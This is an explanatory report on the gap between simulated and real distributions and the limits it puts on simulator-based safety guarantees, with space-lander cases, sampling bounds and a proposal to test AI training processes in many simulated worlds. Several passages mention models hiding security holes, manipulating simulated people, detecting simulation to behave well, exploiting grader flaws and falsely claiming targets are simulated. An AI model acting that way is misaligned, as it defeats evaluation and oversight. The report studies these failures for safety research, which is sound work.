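# The gap between simulated and real-world distributions, and how it limits guarantees drawn from simulators

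## Simulators, distributions and guarantees

A simulator is a program that generates artificial situations and computes what happens when a system acts in them. Engineers use simulators to test spacecraft, robots, self-driving cars and AI models, and often base safety claims on the results, such as "this car will crash on fewer than one trip in a thousand." But people rely on these claims in the real world, which differs from the simulated one. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap, or the reality gap. If the gap is small, or if someone can put a limit on its size, a claim drawn from the simulator carries over to real use. Otherwise, simulator results alone cannot show whether the claim carries over.

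The Japanese company ispace tried to land its HAKUTO-R spacecraft on the Moon on April 26, 2023, after numerous simulated landings. On the way to its landing site, the spacecraft crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and its sensors correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude. As a sensible precaution against a broken sensor, the onboard software filtered out any altitude too far from its own estimate, and from then on the filter blocked the sensor's data. The lander slowed almost to a standstill about 5 km up, with an estimated altitude of zero, then sank slowly until its fuel ran out and it fell. In its analysis of the flight data, ispace (2023) named a late change of landing site as a major cause. The filter may well have worked perfectly over the terrain that the engineers did simulate, but the simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the route.

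### The parts of a simulated test

The lander's guidance software is a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The simulator puts the policy in a situation, such as a descent over particular terrain, and computes the results of its actions. A failure criterion then determines which outcomes count as failures.

The simulator also fixes how often each situation comes up. These probabilities make up the simulated distribution. The real-world distribution is the corresponding set of probabilities for the place where people will actually use the system. Self-driving cars offer a clean definition of how the two enter a safety claim: Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define a car's probability of failure per scenario as, in slightly different notation,

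$$e = \int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$, and $I(x)$ is 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it does not.

So $e$ depends on driving conditions as well as the car. Suppose a car fails on icy roads and nowhere else. If one simulated trip in 10,000 meets ice, $e$ is 0.0001. In a town where one trip in twenty meets ice, the same car has an $e$ of 0.05, 500 times higher. It also depends on what counts as a failure. Zhao and colleagues let "failure" mean a crash, a death, a near miss or a human takeover, depending on what the assessor cares about. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about safety tests of language models, where a stricter judge that flags borderline answers produces a higher harm rate from an unchanged model.

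A simulator can look realistic and still have the wrong distribution. Some recent simulators are world models, neural networks that learn from recordings and generate video of what happens next. *CaliBench* (2026) tests such models on simple random processes whose true odds are known. The individual clips often look realistic, but the models put far too much probability on a few outcomes, sometimes on a single one. For example, a simulated coin could tumble convincingly but always land heads. To estimate $e$, a simulator must produce unlikely outcomes at roughly their true frequency, however realistic its clips look.

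A guarantee here means an upper limit on how often a system fails, under stated assumptions and backed by a proof or statistical evidence. Whether it holds in the real world depends on two differences. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), separates the difference between the simulated and real environments from the difference in how one policy performs in them. The second is written as $|J_s(\pi) - J_r(\pi)|$, where $J_s(\pi)$ and $J_r(\pi)$ are the average scores of policy $\pi$ in the simulator and in reality. This performance gap can be small even with a crude simulator, if the policy does not depend on anything the simulator gets wrong. But even a small error in the simulator can ruin a policy that depends on it.

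People still use simulators, mostly because real tests are slow, expensive or dangerous. Demonstrating a self-driving car's safety through driving alone would take millions or billions of miles, as Zhao and colleagues note, and the industry largely resists the idea because of the cost and risk. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips, faster than real time, and can repeat an experiment exactly, which physical robots cannot do. They can also test whether a car brakes for a child in the road without endangering anyone.

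### What a run of clean tests supports

The simplest statistical guarantee takes one line of algebra. Suppose a system fails with probability at least $e$ on each test, and the tests are independent. It passes any single test with probability at most $1-e$, so it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability at most

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e$ at 1% and $n$ at 299, this comes to 0.0495, so a system that fails at least 1% of the time would pass all 299 tests less than 5% of the time. A tester who sees no failures in 299 tests can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the system fails less than 1% of the time. With 298 tests the figure is slightly above 5%, so the tester cannot make that claim at 95% confidence.

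The 95% confidence level means that the procedure would pass an unsafe system at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system is safe, which also depends on how plausible its safety was before testing.

The number of clean tests needed grows quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 clean tests for a failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A claim that the failure rate is below $e$ takes roughly $3/e$ clean tests, so a one-in-a-million claim needs about three million. With exactly one failure, the 1% claim takes 473 tests instead of 299, assuming that the tester fixed the number in advance. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934, and cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 work for the point that very small failure probabilities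 need very many trials.

A benchmark result with no failures can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Kaur considers a language model that produces no harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 prompts, and asks how well this result distinguishes a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence either way. The same result is more than enough, though, to support a claim that the harm rate is less than 1%.

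All of these numbers hold only for further draws from the same distribution, a condition people tend to omit when they quote them. The tester has learned about $e$ only under the $p(x)$ that generated the tests. If real use follows a different $p(x)$, the conclusion may be false even though the algebra is correct. Kaur lists "distributional validity" as a separate requirement from having enough tests, and running more tests does not help meet it.

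Simulators make this easy to overlook because they satisfy the formula's other assumptions so well. Those assumptions are doubtful on real roads. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that successive decisions by a car's software are often linked, so independence holds only approximately at best. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that companies usually update their cars during road testing, so the failure rate is not constant either. In a simulator, a tester can freeze the software and draw each scenario independently. This produces a rigorous statement about the simulated distribution, which can make an unchecked claim about the real one seem rigorous too.

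The clause also rules out a common shortcut, in which testers pick difficult scenarios by hand and assume that a system that survives these will survive anything. The formula does not apply to 299 hand-picked scenarios as they stand, because they are not draws from $p(x)$. Picking scenarios by hand may still be a good way to find bugs, though Zhao and colleagues are not convinced that it always beats random testing.

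The gap is most serious when the simulator gives a real event a probability of zero. The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars in 2016. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the lander rotated unexpectedly fast after its parachute opened, briefly exceeding the range that its rotation sensor could measure. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* reports that the inquiry found the statistical simulation runs had included no worst-case scenarios. The engineers did not expect motion outside the sensor's range, so they had no firm specification for how the guidance software should respond to it. More runs from the same distribution would presumably not have revealed the problem.

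In AI alignment, the method in *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) treats every simulated result as conditional on the program that generated the scenarios. Where that program is not well calibrated against known cases, the paper interprets the results as bounds under stated assumptions rather than real-world frequencies.

### Chance within a world and chance over worlds

Most simulators contain randomness at two levels, though this report has so far treated "the distribution" as one thing. Within one world, where the physics, people and institutions are fixed, episodes still differ, for example because traffic varies or a sensor reading is noisy. The world itself can also vary, with different friction, drivers or laws. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) illustrates the distinction with an agent that will have to play an unspecified arcade game. Which game it will face is uncertainty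 about the world, while the shape of the next piece, if the game is Tetris, is chance within a world.

The same structure also appears outside games and robotics. *Planning as Inference in Epidemiological Models* (2020) nests one simulation inside another. The inner one runs many random epidemics with fixed parameters and estimates what share stay under a chosen threshold. The outer one varies the parameters and keeps the settings for which that share is high enough.

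Statisticians call randomness "aleatory" if it remains however much one knows, and uncertainty "epistemic" if it comes from ignorance. Chance within a world is mostly aleatory, while chance over worlds usually represents epistemic uncertainty. For example, a simulator tries many values for the friction of the floor because the designer does not know the true one. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains that collecting more data can reduce only the epistemic part.

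For a claim that covers new worlds, the $n$ in the formula has to count worlds rather than episodes. Suppose a warehouse robot always slips on one type of floor, and the simulator puts that floor into one warehouse in ten. A tester who generates a single warehouse and runs 10,000 episodes in it has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. That result would support a strong claim about that one warehouse (a failure rate below about 0.03%) but almost no claim about other warehouses. If the tester instead ran one episode in each of 299 separately generated warehouses, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 2 in 100 trillion.

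*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) builds a guarantee at this upper level. It uses a sample of training environments to derive a limit on a robot controller's average cost across new environments from the same distribution. In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025) proposes testing AI training processes across many simulated worlds. Because there is only one real world, nobody can check the distribution over worlds by sampling more real ones, so Kalai asks for a distribution from which the real world is "a plausible sample."

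### Early history of the reality gap

Roboticists ran into the problem in the early 1990s, in evolutionary robotics. Researchers started with random robot controllers, scored how each one behaved, bred variations on the best and repeated this for many generations. This took so many trials that the obvious choice was to run them in simulation. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would "completely fail" on real ones. He argued that real sensors give fuzzy readings at best and often return something else entirely.

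*Noise and The Reality Gap*, a 1995 paper by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey of the University of Sussex, tested how noise in a simulator affects how well robot controllers transfer to the real machine. The researchers built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, and fitted it to measurements from the real robot. They evolved controllers in simulation for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. For each task they did five runs with no random noise, five with the amount they had measured on the robot, and five with double that amount. A run for obstacle avoidance simulated about 11 hours of driving in about 40 minutes of computing. They then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and scored, out of 10, how closely its behavior matched the simulation.

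| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance (average match) | Light seeking (average match) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double the measured amount | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores were subjective and each average covers only five runs, so the table is weak evidence for any precise claim about noise. Two individual failures are more informative. One controller, evolved without noise, scored well by circling the simulated room indefinitely, turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and hit things because the controller was blind on one side. Another controller, evolved with double noise, drove almost perfectly towards the lamp in simulation but jittered nearly on the spot in reality. It had evolved to depend on random jolts to its sensor readings that the real sensors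 did not produce.

Jakobi and colleagues concluded that careful simulation with realistic noise can work for simple cases. They conceded that the Khepera, with its very precise motors, is probably far easier to simulate than most robots. They also expected the approach to quickly become less feasible as robots interacted with their surroundings in more complex ways.

The worry spread from small robots to engineering in general. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) observed that simulation and rapid prototyping had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything" if the conditions were idealized enough. They wrote that systems often fail "cryptically and catastrophically" once deployed. The safety researcher David Woods later named this Doyle's catch. The reason Alderson and Doyle gave is that making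 a system work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to keep it working when its parts and surroundings vary. A demonstration under ideal conditions therefore leaves most of the engineering untested.

Since then, many robots trained in simulation have worked in the real world. In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues list four-legged robots that learned in simulation to walk over difficult terrain, and drones whose simulator-trained policies beat human champions at racing. People established those successes by testing the real robots and drones. Aljalbout and colleagues still warn that a policy can do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies," much as the Khepera did with its right angles.

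## Testing a training process on many simulated worlds

The Sussex researchers evolved each controller in simulation and then loaded that same controller onto the real robot. In a talk in April 2025, Kalai, who worked on safety at OpenAI, proposed transferring only the training code, not the models trained in simulation. The developer would run that code afresh on real data, so the model that people eventually use would never need to enter a simulator.

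The reason to test the training process is that finished models are hard to evaluate, especially if they become more intelligent than the people testing them. Kalai's slides for *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), give the example of a future AI writing code that looks safe but hides a security hole that even a superintelligent overseer could not detect. In a simulated world, testers could let events play out and see whether anyone came to harm, which they cannot safely do in reality, instead of having to find the hole by reading the code.

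### From training code to a failure rate

The proposal begins with the training process, a program written by people that takes in data and returns a trained model. The program includes whatever alignment methods its developers believe in, such as tools for inspecting a model's internals. It does not include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because every run produces new ones.

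The developer then builds many worlds, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated actors. The worlds can differ a great deal. In Kalai's examples, the same process produces a language model in one world and a chess player in another, and a third world is set on Mars. If the process would train on the internet in our world, it has to train on what the simulated inhabitants have written in a simulated one.

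Each world also needs a program that determines whether the model has failed. Kalai sees this as a way to give a testable meaning to principles such as "don't kill everyone", since a program can check whether the simulated people are still alive. Other programs could check whether an AI has taken control, whether a malicious actor has used it to cause a disaster, or whether it treats people unfairly. A program could also compare how the world turns out with and without the AI.

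Finally, the developer runs the process in each world, releases the resulting model among the simulated actors and records whether it fails. Write $A$ for the process, $Q$ for the distribution over worlds, $D_w$ for the training data of world $w$, and $F_w$ for that world's failure program, which returns 1 for a failure. The failure rate of the process is then

$$e_Q = \Pr_{w \sim Q}\left[F_w(A(D_w)) = 1\right].$$

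*Admissibility Alignment* also samples worlds from a generator, but it puts the same fixed policy into all of them. When testing a training process, the model $A(D_w)$ differs from world to world, and only the code that produced it stays the same.

### What the theorem covers

According to the theorem, which Kalai described without giving its details, a process that does not fail on worlds sampled from a distribution will, with high probability, not fail on future draws from that distribution. The formula for clean tests gives plausible numbers, counting one training run in one world as one test. If a process succeeds in 299 independently drawn worlds, then with 95% confidence it fails in fewer than 1% of worlds drawn from $Q$.

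This covers one process, which the developer must choose before drawing the worlds. Real developers would probably try many versions and keep one that passed, which gives an unsafe version more chances to pass by luck. With 20 candidates, the developer needs 597 worlds instead of 299 to support the 1% claim with at most a 5% chance that any unsafe candidate passes. A developer who repairs the process after a failure also needs new worlds, because the repair may work only on the old ones.

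The arithmetic also applies only if a single run settles whether the process has failed in a given world. That is reasonable for human extinction, but for a criterion such as "the model gives harmful advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations", the tester also has to estimate a rate within each world. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, work out a two-level test of this kind. They draw requirements at random, each with its own test cases and acceptable level of loss, and check one fixed model against all of them. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the tester wants 95% confidence that the model exceeds the acceptable level by more than 0.1 on at most 1% of requirements. Their theorem requires 35 test cases for each of 600 requirements, and the model has to pass all 600 requirements. This is about double the usual 299 because the theorem relies on 35 cases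 to catch a violation only half the time. The same calculation works if each draw is a world with its own newly trained model.

Kalai said in the talk that no paper on the proposal existed yet, and he does not seem to have published one since. His slides for the December 2025 tutorial mention simulation only in a list of tools that might help evaluate future AI.

### Two earlier results

Kalai says the idea is loosely based on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research, but he did not name it. It was most likely *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* by Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020), which appeared at a conference in 2021. The other 2021 papers on his publication list, on subjects such as programming puzzles and classifiers that abstain, fit less well.

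Garg and colleagues study programs that learn from several domains and then have to work in new ones. For example, a program might learn to recognize road signs from pictures taken in Florida, Wyoming and Alabama, and then face pictures from other states. The paper assumes that the training domains and the future ones come from the same distribution over domains. A short proof shows why the number of domains matters. If the learner keeps only the first example from each domain, those examples are independent draws from the overall distribution, so the ordinary guarantees of learning theory apply to them.

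The researchers also tested a method for telling faculty pages from student pages, course pages and so on, using web pages from several universities. Some features predicted the category very well at one university but not at another, and dropping them improved the predictions for universities outside the training set. Variety across domains can therefore expose rules that work only in some domains, and Kalai wants a variety of worlds for the same reason. But the paper calls generalization to arbitrary domains "clearly impossible", since no program should be expected to recognize a yield sign if it has never seen anything like one.

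The other result is a sampling bound that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, proved for a single policy in a single simulator. Testers run the policy and collect simulated histories, and a person judges whether each history is acceptable or catastrophic. If the testers collect at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\nu)}{\delta}$$

histories and the person accepts them all, then with confidence $1-\nu$ the policy produces catastrophes in at most a share $\delta$ of its histories in that simulator. For $\delta$ of 1% and $\nu$ of 5% this gives 300 histories, one more than the exact formula, because the proof uses an approximation.

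Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use almost the same mathematics as Kalai, but their claim is much narrower because it covers only how a finished policy behaves in the simulator. They accept that a policy that passes could still do harm in the real world, but they class such harm as a "butterfly effect" or as malicious use, and consider neither to be specifically an AI problem. This definition makes theorems easier to prove, but it leaves out the sim-to-real gap. If a car drives safely in simulation but hits people in reality because the simulator modeled the brakes incorrectly, most people would want a safety guarantee to cover that. Kalai's "plausible sample" condition is meant to extend the guarantee to the real world.

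The two proposals also differ in who or what judges a simulated history. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person watching the history can tell whether it is acceptable, but they give an example where this assumption fails. A chatbot rewarded for making people happy might gradually make them less intelligent, and an observer would see only cheerful conversations. Kalai's failure program can do better than an observer because it can read any quantity the simulator tracks, but it cannot read one the simulator leaves out, such as people's intelligence in the chatbot example.

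### What "a plausible sample" could mean

Kalai calls it "kind of a funny problem" that the designer has to work backwards and invent a distribution "from which the real world is a plausible sample". "Plausible sample" could mean at least three things, and how much of the guarantee still holds depends on which is meant.

If the real world is a draw from $Q$, the guarantee applies in full. After 299 simulated worlds without a failure, the real world is the 300th draw, and a process with a failure rate of 1% or more would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the first 299.

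The real world was not drawn from $Q$, so the closest realistic substitute is to treat $Q$ as the designer's beliefs, giving each world the probability that the designer thinks it has of being ours. The 1% is then an upper bound on the designer's own probability of failure, and someone with different beliefs need not accept it. $Q$ must also be consistent with what the designer already knows, so chess worlds and Mars worlds should get a probability of zero.

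Suppose that a process fails in every world where people connect their AI models to the internet, and that they do so in only one in 200 of the worlds drawn from $Q$. The process has a 22% chance of passing 299 tests. If it does, the tester will report that it fails in fewer than 1% of simulated worlds, which is true because the rate is 0.5%. But people in our world do connect their models to the internet, so the process is certain to fail here.

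**The real world lies within the range of $Q$.** This assumption requires only that $Q$ can produce our world, however small the probability. It is a form of the realizability assumption, and it does not support the guarantee. If $Q$ produces a world like ours once in a million draws, 299 draws will miss every such world 99.97% of the time. The assumption would be enough only if the developer could test every world that $Q$ can produce, or prove something about all of them.

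Even this weak condition may be hard to meet. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) discusses the corresponding problem for programs that learn by choosing among hypotheses about their environment. If the environment contains agents at least as powerful as the learner, none of the hypotheses is correct. Simulated worlds probably have a similar problem, since the real world will contain many AI systems as capable as the one being tested, along with the people and computers that run the simulation.

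**The real world is not much rarer in $Q$ than in reality.** This is probably closest to the everyday meaning of "plausible", and it supports a weaker guarantee. Suppose a share $q$ of the worlds in $Q$ are of the same kind as ours. Failures in those worlds are part of the overall failure rate, so $e_Q \ge q \, e_{\text{kind}}$, where $e_{\text{kind}}$ is the failure rate among worlds of our kind. Therefore

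$$e_{\text{kind}} \le \frac{e_Q}{q}.$$

If 2% of the simulated worlds are like ours, then 299 worlds without a failure show only that the process fails in fewer than half of the worlds like ours. To lower that limit to 1%, the developer would need about 15,000 worlds without a failure. The guarantee still holds when worlds like ours are rare, but it weakens in proportion to their rarity.

It is hard to decide what counts as "our kind". If the description is narrow, such as worlds with our exact history up to 2026, $q$ is so small that the limit is vacuous, while a broad one, such as worlds with an internet, gives a large enough $q$ but may leave out the feature that makes the process fail. The developer must also still assume that our world is a typical member of its kind, which is in effect assuming a literal draw again, this time from a smaller set of worlds. That seems more reasonable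 than the original assumption.

### Why one real world cannot confirm the choice

A researcher can check the distribution over domains for road signs by training a program on signs from 40 US states and testing it on the other ten. Nobody can do this with worlds, because there is only one real world to test on. If a company releases its model and nothing goes wrong, that is one successful test from the right distribution, and at 95% confidence it shows only that the failure rate is below 95%. This result also comes after the decision that the guarantee was supposed to inform.

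Facts about our world can count against a proposed $Q$. For instance, if no simulated economy ever has a financial crisis, something is wrong with the simulator. But two distributions can agree on everything observed so far and disagree about what happens once a very capable model is in use. Suppose a process always produces a model that misbehaves, and disaster follows only if the authorities fail to notice in time. One designer builds worlds in which they notice 99.5% of the time, and another builds worlds in which they notice half the time. The same process then has a failure rate of 0.5% in the first designer's worlds and 50% in the second's. We cannot determine from historical data which designer is right, because no such event has happened, although smaller incidents might give some indirect evidence.

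An alternative is to study the process in the one world where it will be used. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside assessors examine a developer's real training runs, for example by checking whether training rewards a model for exploiting flaws in its grading instead of doing the task. This method needs no assumption about $Q$, but it gives no failure rate because the assessors see only a handful of runs in one world. They also cannot let a disaster play out. The two methods would probably work best together, because designers could use the flaws that assessors find in real runs to decide what to put into their simulated worlds.

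### Simple worlds, strict worlds and cost

Kalai concedes that the method can go wrong if the simulators are "too strict" or not complex enough. In a world that is too simple, the process may have no opportunity to fail. For example, an AI cannot seize computer networks, power stations or armies in a simulated world that has none, so the program that checks for a takeover will return "no failure" even for the worst process. Adding such worlds to $Q$ lowers the measured failure rate but does not make the process safer.

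As with the Schiaparelli lander, drawing more simulated worlds would not reveal a danger that the designers never thought of. Using an AI system to invent the worlds might help, since it could produce far more variety than a human team. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using AI to generate requirements in a similar way, and warn that the generator and the model under test might have the same blind spots.

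Worlds that are too strict cause the opposite problem. Suppose that no process could succeed in 3% of worlds, because the failure program counts harmless events or because disaster would happen even without the AI. Then even a perfect process has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of passing in all 299 worlds. The developer will be tempted to call the worlds where the process failed unfair and remove them. Some will have been unfair, but a developer who removes worlds after seeing the results can make any process pass. Comparing each world with and without the AI is a better remedy, because worlds where disaster would have happened anyway no longer count against the process.

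Cost may be the most serious practical objection, and Kalai acknowledges it. Every world needs its own training data and complete training run. The 1% claim would take 299 runs, while a developer of the largest models can presumably afford only a few at full scale. Testing with smaller models would be cheaper, but the guarantee would then cover the process only when it trains small models.

Existing experiments on training methods are far smaller. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* applied one training pipeline to three models that differed in their earlier training data, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of that data. As a test of the pipeline in Kalai's sense, three clean results would show only that it fails less than about 63% of the time, and only if the three datasets were random draws from $Q$. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods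 against ten kinds of alignment failure and found that the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. That is encouraging for testing a process at small scale and using it at a larger one, though 4.5 times is a modest increase.

Nobody has data from a world that contains a superhuman model, yet the simulated people would have to respond realistically to arguments, inventions and manipulation beyond anything in the historical record. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted in 2020 that simulating human interactions is harder even than simulating traffic, and that for a system trained this way "the simulator *is* the ceiling". The same limit applies to testing. If the simulated people are harder to fool than real ones, a manipulative model will look safe. A capable enough model might also recognize that its world is artificial and behave well for that reason.

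### What the method offers without a guarantee

Kalai's main reply is that a broad range of worlds is better than one detailed simulation. If the detailed simulation is wrong, the developer gets no guarantee, but a broad range may still catch problems. He compares this to testing whether something works on many people, or even on animals, before relying on it for oneself.

This argument seems right for finding problems. A process that fails in 10% of worlds of every kind has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 30 worlds, even if none of them looks much like ours, so a search for failures can include worlds such as Mars. The argument is weaker for a guarantee, because each world unlike ours lowers $q$ and so loosens the limit for our kind of world. Someone who wants a guarantee should vary what is unknown about the real world, such as how quickly institutions react, and keep what is known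 fixed.

A failure also proves, without any assumption about $Q$, that the process can produce a dangerous model. The developer can then look for the cause and ask whether it exists in the real world. Finding no failures is much less informative on its own, since the worlds may have been too easy.

Evidence from 2026 makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a failure by saying that the model knew it was in a simulation and would have behaved differently in reality. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) examines a case in which an Anthropic model wrongly claimed that its targets were simulated. It found that models make such claims even when the evidence available to them does not support the claims. The investigators suspect that training may favor models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They recommend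 that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation.

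## How errors in a simulator weaken a guarantee

To turn a limit on a system's simulated failure rate into a limit on its real one, a developer also needs to measure the simulator's error. Of the two standard measures, one gives an amount to add to the simulated failure rate, and the other gives a factor to multiply it by. The same tests can support very different claims depending on which measure the developer uses, and with either one, the limit on real failures becomes much weaker when the system acts many times in a row.

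### Errors that add

Let $P$ be the real-world distribution and $Q$ the simulated one, both over whole episodes. An episode includes the situation, the system's actions and everything that follows. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_B \left|P(B) - Q(B)\right|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. "The system fails" is one of the events $B$, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than this distance. Therefore

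$$e_{\text{real}} \le e_{\text{sim}} + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Suppose a developer proves that a car crashes on at most one simulated trip in a million, and the distance between the simulated and real distributions is 0.001. The real crash rate is then at most 0.001001, or about one in a thousand. This bound is about a thousand times weaker than the one proved in simulation, even though the simulator matches reality to within a tenth of a percentage point.

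Most of the testing behind that claim also added little. About three million clean simulated trips support the one-in-a-million rate, while 2,995 support a rate of 0.1%. Adding the 0.1% distance between the simulated and real distributions gives a real-world limit of 0.1001% for the three million trips and 0.2% for the 2,995. So a thousand times more testing only halves the limit, and no amount of simulation can bring it below 0.1%.

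The real crash rate can nearly reach this limit. Suppose the simulator matches reality exactly except that it omits trips on flooded roads, which make up one real trip in a thousand. The distance is then exactly 0.001. If the car always crashes on flooded roads, its real crash rate is almost equal to the limit.

The bound holds only if $P$ and $Q$ cover whole episodes. If the developer compared only the starting situations, such as weather and traffic, the distance could be zero even if the simulator modelled the brakes incorrectly. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) addresses the same problem for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. The distance in its additive bound compares only the inputs, so the bound needs another term for inputs whose correct label differs between the two domains. The equivalent for a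 car is a situation that ends safely in the simulator but in a crash on the road.

Ben-David and colleagues also note that nobody can accurately estimate total variation distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. In the flooded-road example, someone who records 1,000 real trips has a 37% chance of seeing no flood. To be fairly sure that the simulator omits no event that occurs more than once in a million trips, they would need to record about three million real trips, as many as they would need to test the car directly. Recording ordinary drivers is safer than testing an unproven car, but needing so many real trips removes much of the reason for using a simulator.

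### Errors that multiply

The density ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ is how many times more likely an episode $x$ is in the real world than in the simulator. If it never exceeds some number $C$, then every failure is at most $C$ times as likely in reality, and so

$$e_{\text{real}} \le C \, e_{\text{sim}}.$$

Ice was 500 times as common in the real town as in the simulator, so for the car that fails only on ice, $C$ is 500 and the limit equals the real failure rate. The limit for "worlds of our kind" in Kalai's proposal has the same form, with $C = 1/q$.

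This bound is useful for claims about rare failures. With $C = 100$, a simulated failure rate of one in a million gives a real-world limit of one in 10,000. But a simulated rate of 1% gives a real-world limit of 100%, which is true of any system.

If the simulator never produces an event that can happen in reality, the density ratio for that event is infinite, and so is $C$. The multiplicative bound then gives no limit, however unlikely the event is. The Schiaparelli lander's simulations probably left out such an event. The additive bound still works, because a missing event adds only its own probability to the bound. But that probability can be far larger than the failure rate the developer wants to claim.

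Both bounds can fail to give a useful guarantee even when the simulator leaves nothing out. Suppose that crosswinds follow a bell curve in both the simulator and reality, but the real winds have a 10% larger standard deviation. A drone crashes whenever a gust from its left exceeds five of the simulator's standard deviations. It crashes on 0.29 flights per million in the simulator and 2.7 per million in reality. The simulator understates the crash rate about tenfold, but the drone is still very safe. The total variation distance is about 0.046, so the additive bound allows crashes on about 4.6% of real flights. The multiplicative bound gives no guarantee, because the density ratio grows without limit as gusts get stronger.

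Combining the two works much better. Choose a value of $C$, apply the multiplicative bound to the episodes whose ratio is at most $C$, and assume that the system fails in all the others:

$$e_{\text{real}} \le C \, e_{\text{sim}} + P\left(\text{ratio exceeds } C\right).$$

With $C = 10$, the drone's limit comes to about 4.6 crashes in a million flights, not far above the true 2.7. The last term is easy to calculate in this example because the real winds are known. Normally it is difficult, because someone has to estimate it and real data is scarcest for the events it covers.

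### Errors over many steps

So far the distance has been between whole episodes, but engineers usually check a simulator one step at a time, by asking how well it predicts the next state from the current one. Suppose that, in every state and for every action, the simulator's distribution over next states is within a total variation distance $\delta$ of the real one. Imagine running the simulator and reality side by side from the same start, with their random events matched as closely as the two distributions allow. At each step they separate with probability at most $\delta$. After $T$ steps they are still together with probability at least $(1-\delta)^T$, so for whole episodes

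$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le 1 - (1-\delta)^T.$$

With a per-step distance of 0.001 and a thousand steps, this comes to 0.63, so up to 63% of episodes can differ even though each step is 99.9% right. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a thousand steps in under two minutes.

A real system can reach this figure. Suppose a simulated robot never falls, and the real one falls with probability 0.001 at each step. The per-step distance is then 0.001, and about 63% of real thousand-step episodes include a fall. To keep the total distance below one in a million over a thousand steps, the per-step distance would have to be about one in a billion.

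Density ratios also compound, and faster. Even if each step is at most 1.01 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the ratio for a thousand-step episode can reach $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. A simulated failure rate of one in a million then guarantees only that the real-world rate is at most about 2%.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error at each step into two parts. The first is the error the simulator makes when predicting from the correct state. The second comes from starting the step in the wrong state, and it occurs even if the simulator predicts perfectly from there. The first part stays within a fixed limit at every step, but the second can build up. For example, a driving simulator that slightly underestimates braking distance makes a small error at the first traffic light. A few junctions later, the simulated car may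 catch a green light that the real car misses, after which the two cars face different traffic.

Developers who train policies inside learned simulators often keep simulated episodes short to limit how much errors compound. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2022) attributes the use of runs of fewer than ten steps to this compounding. Over ten steps, a per-step distance of 0.001 grows to only about 0.01. Short episodes are sensible for training, but a safety claim about a two-minute drive requires episodes that last two minutes.

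### The simulation lemma

The standard result on compounding errors is the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* while designing a program that learns about an unknown environment by acting in it. They needed to know how accurate the program's model of the environment had to be for plans made with that model to be reliable.

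The lemma concerns Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected total of discounted rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99.

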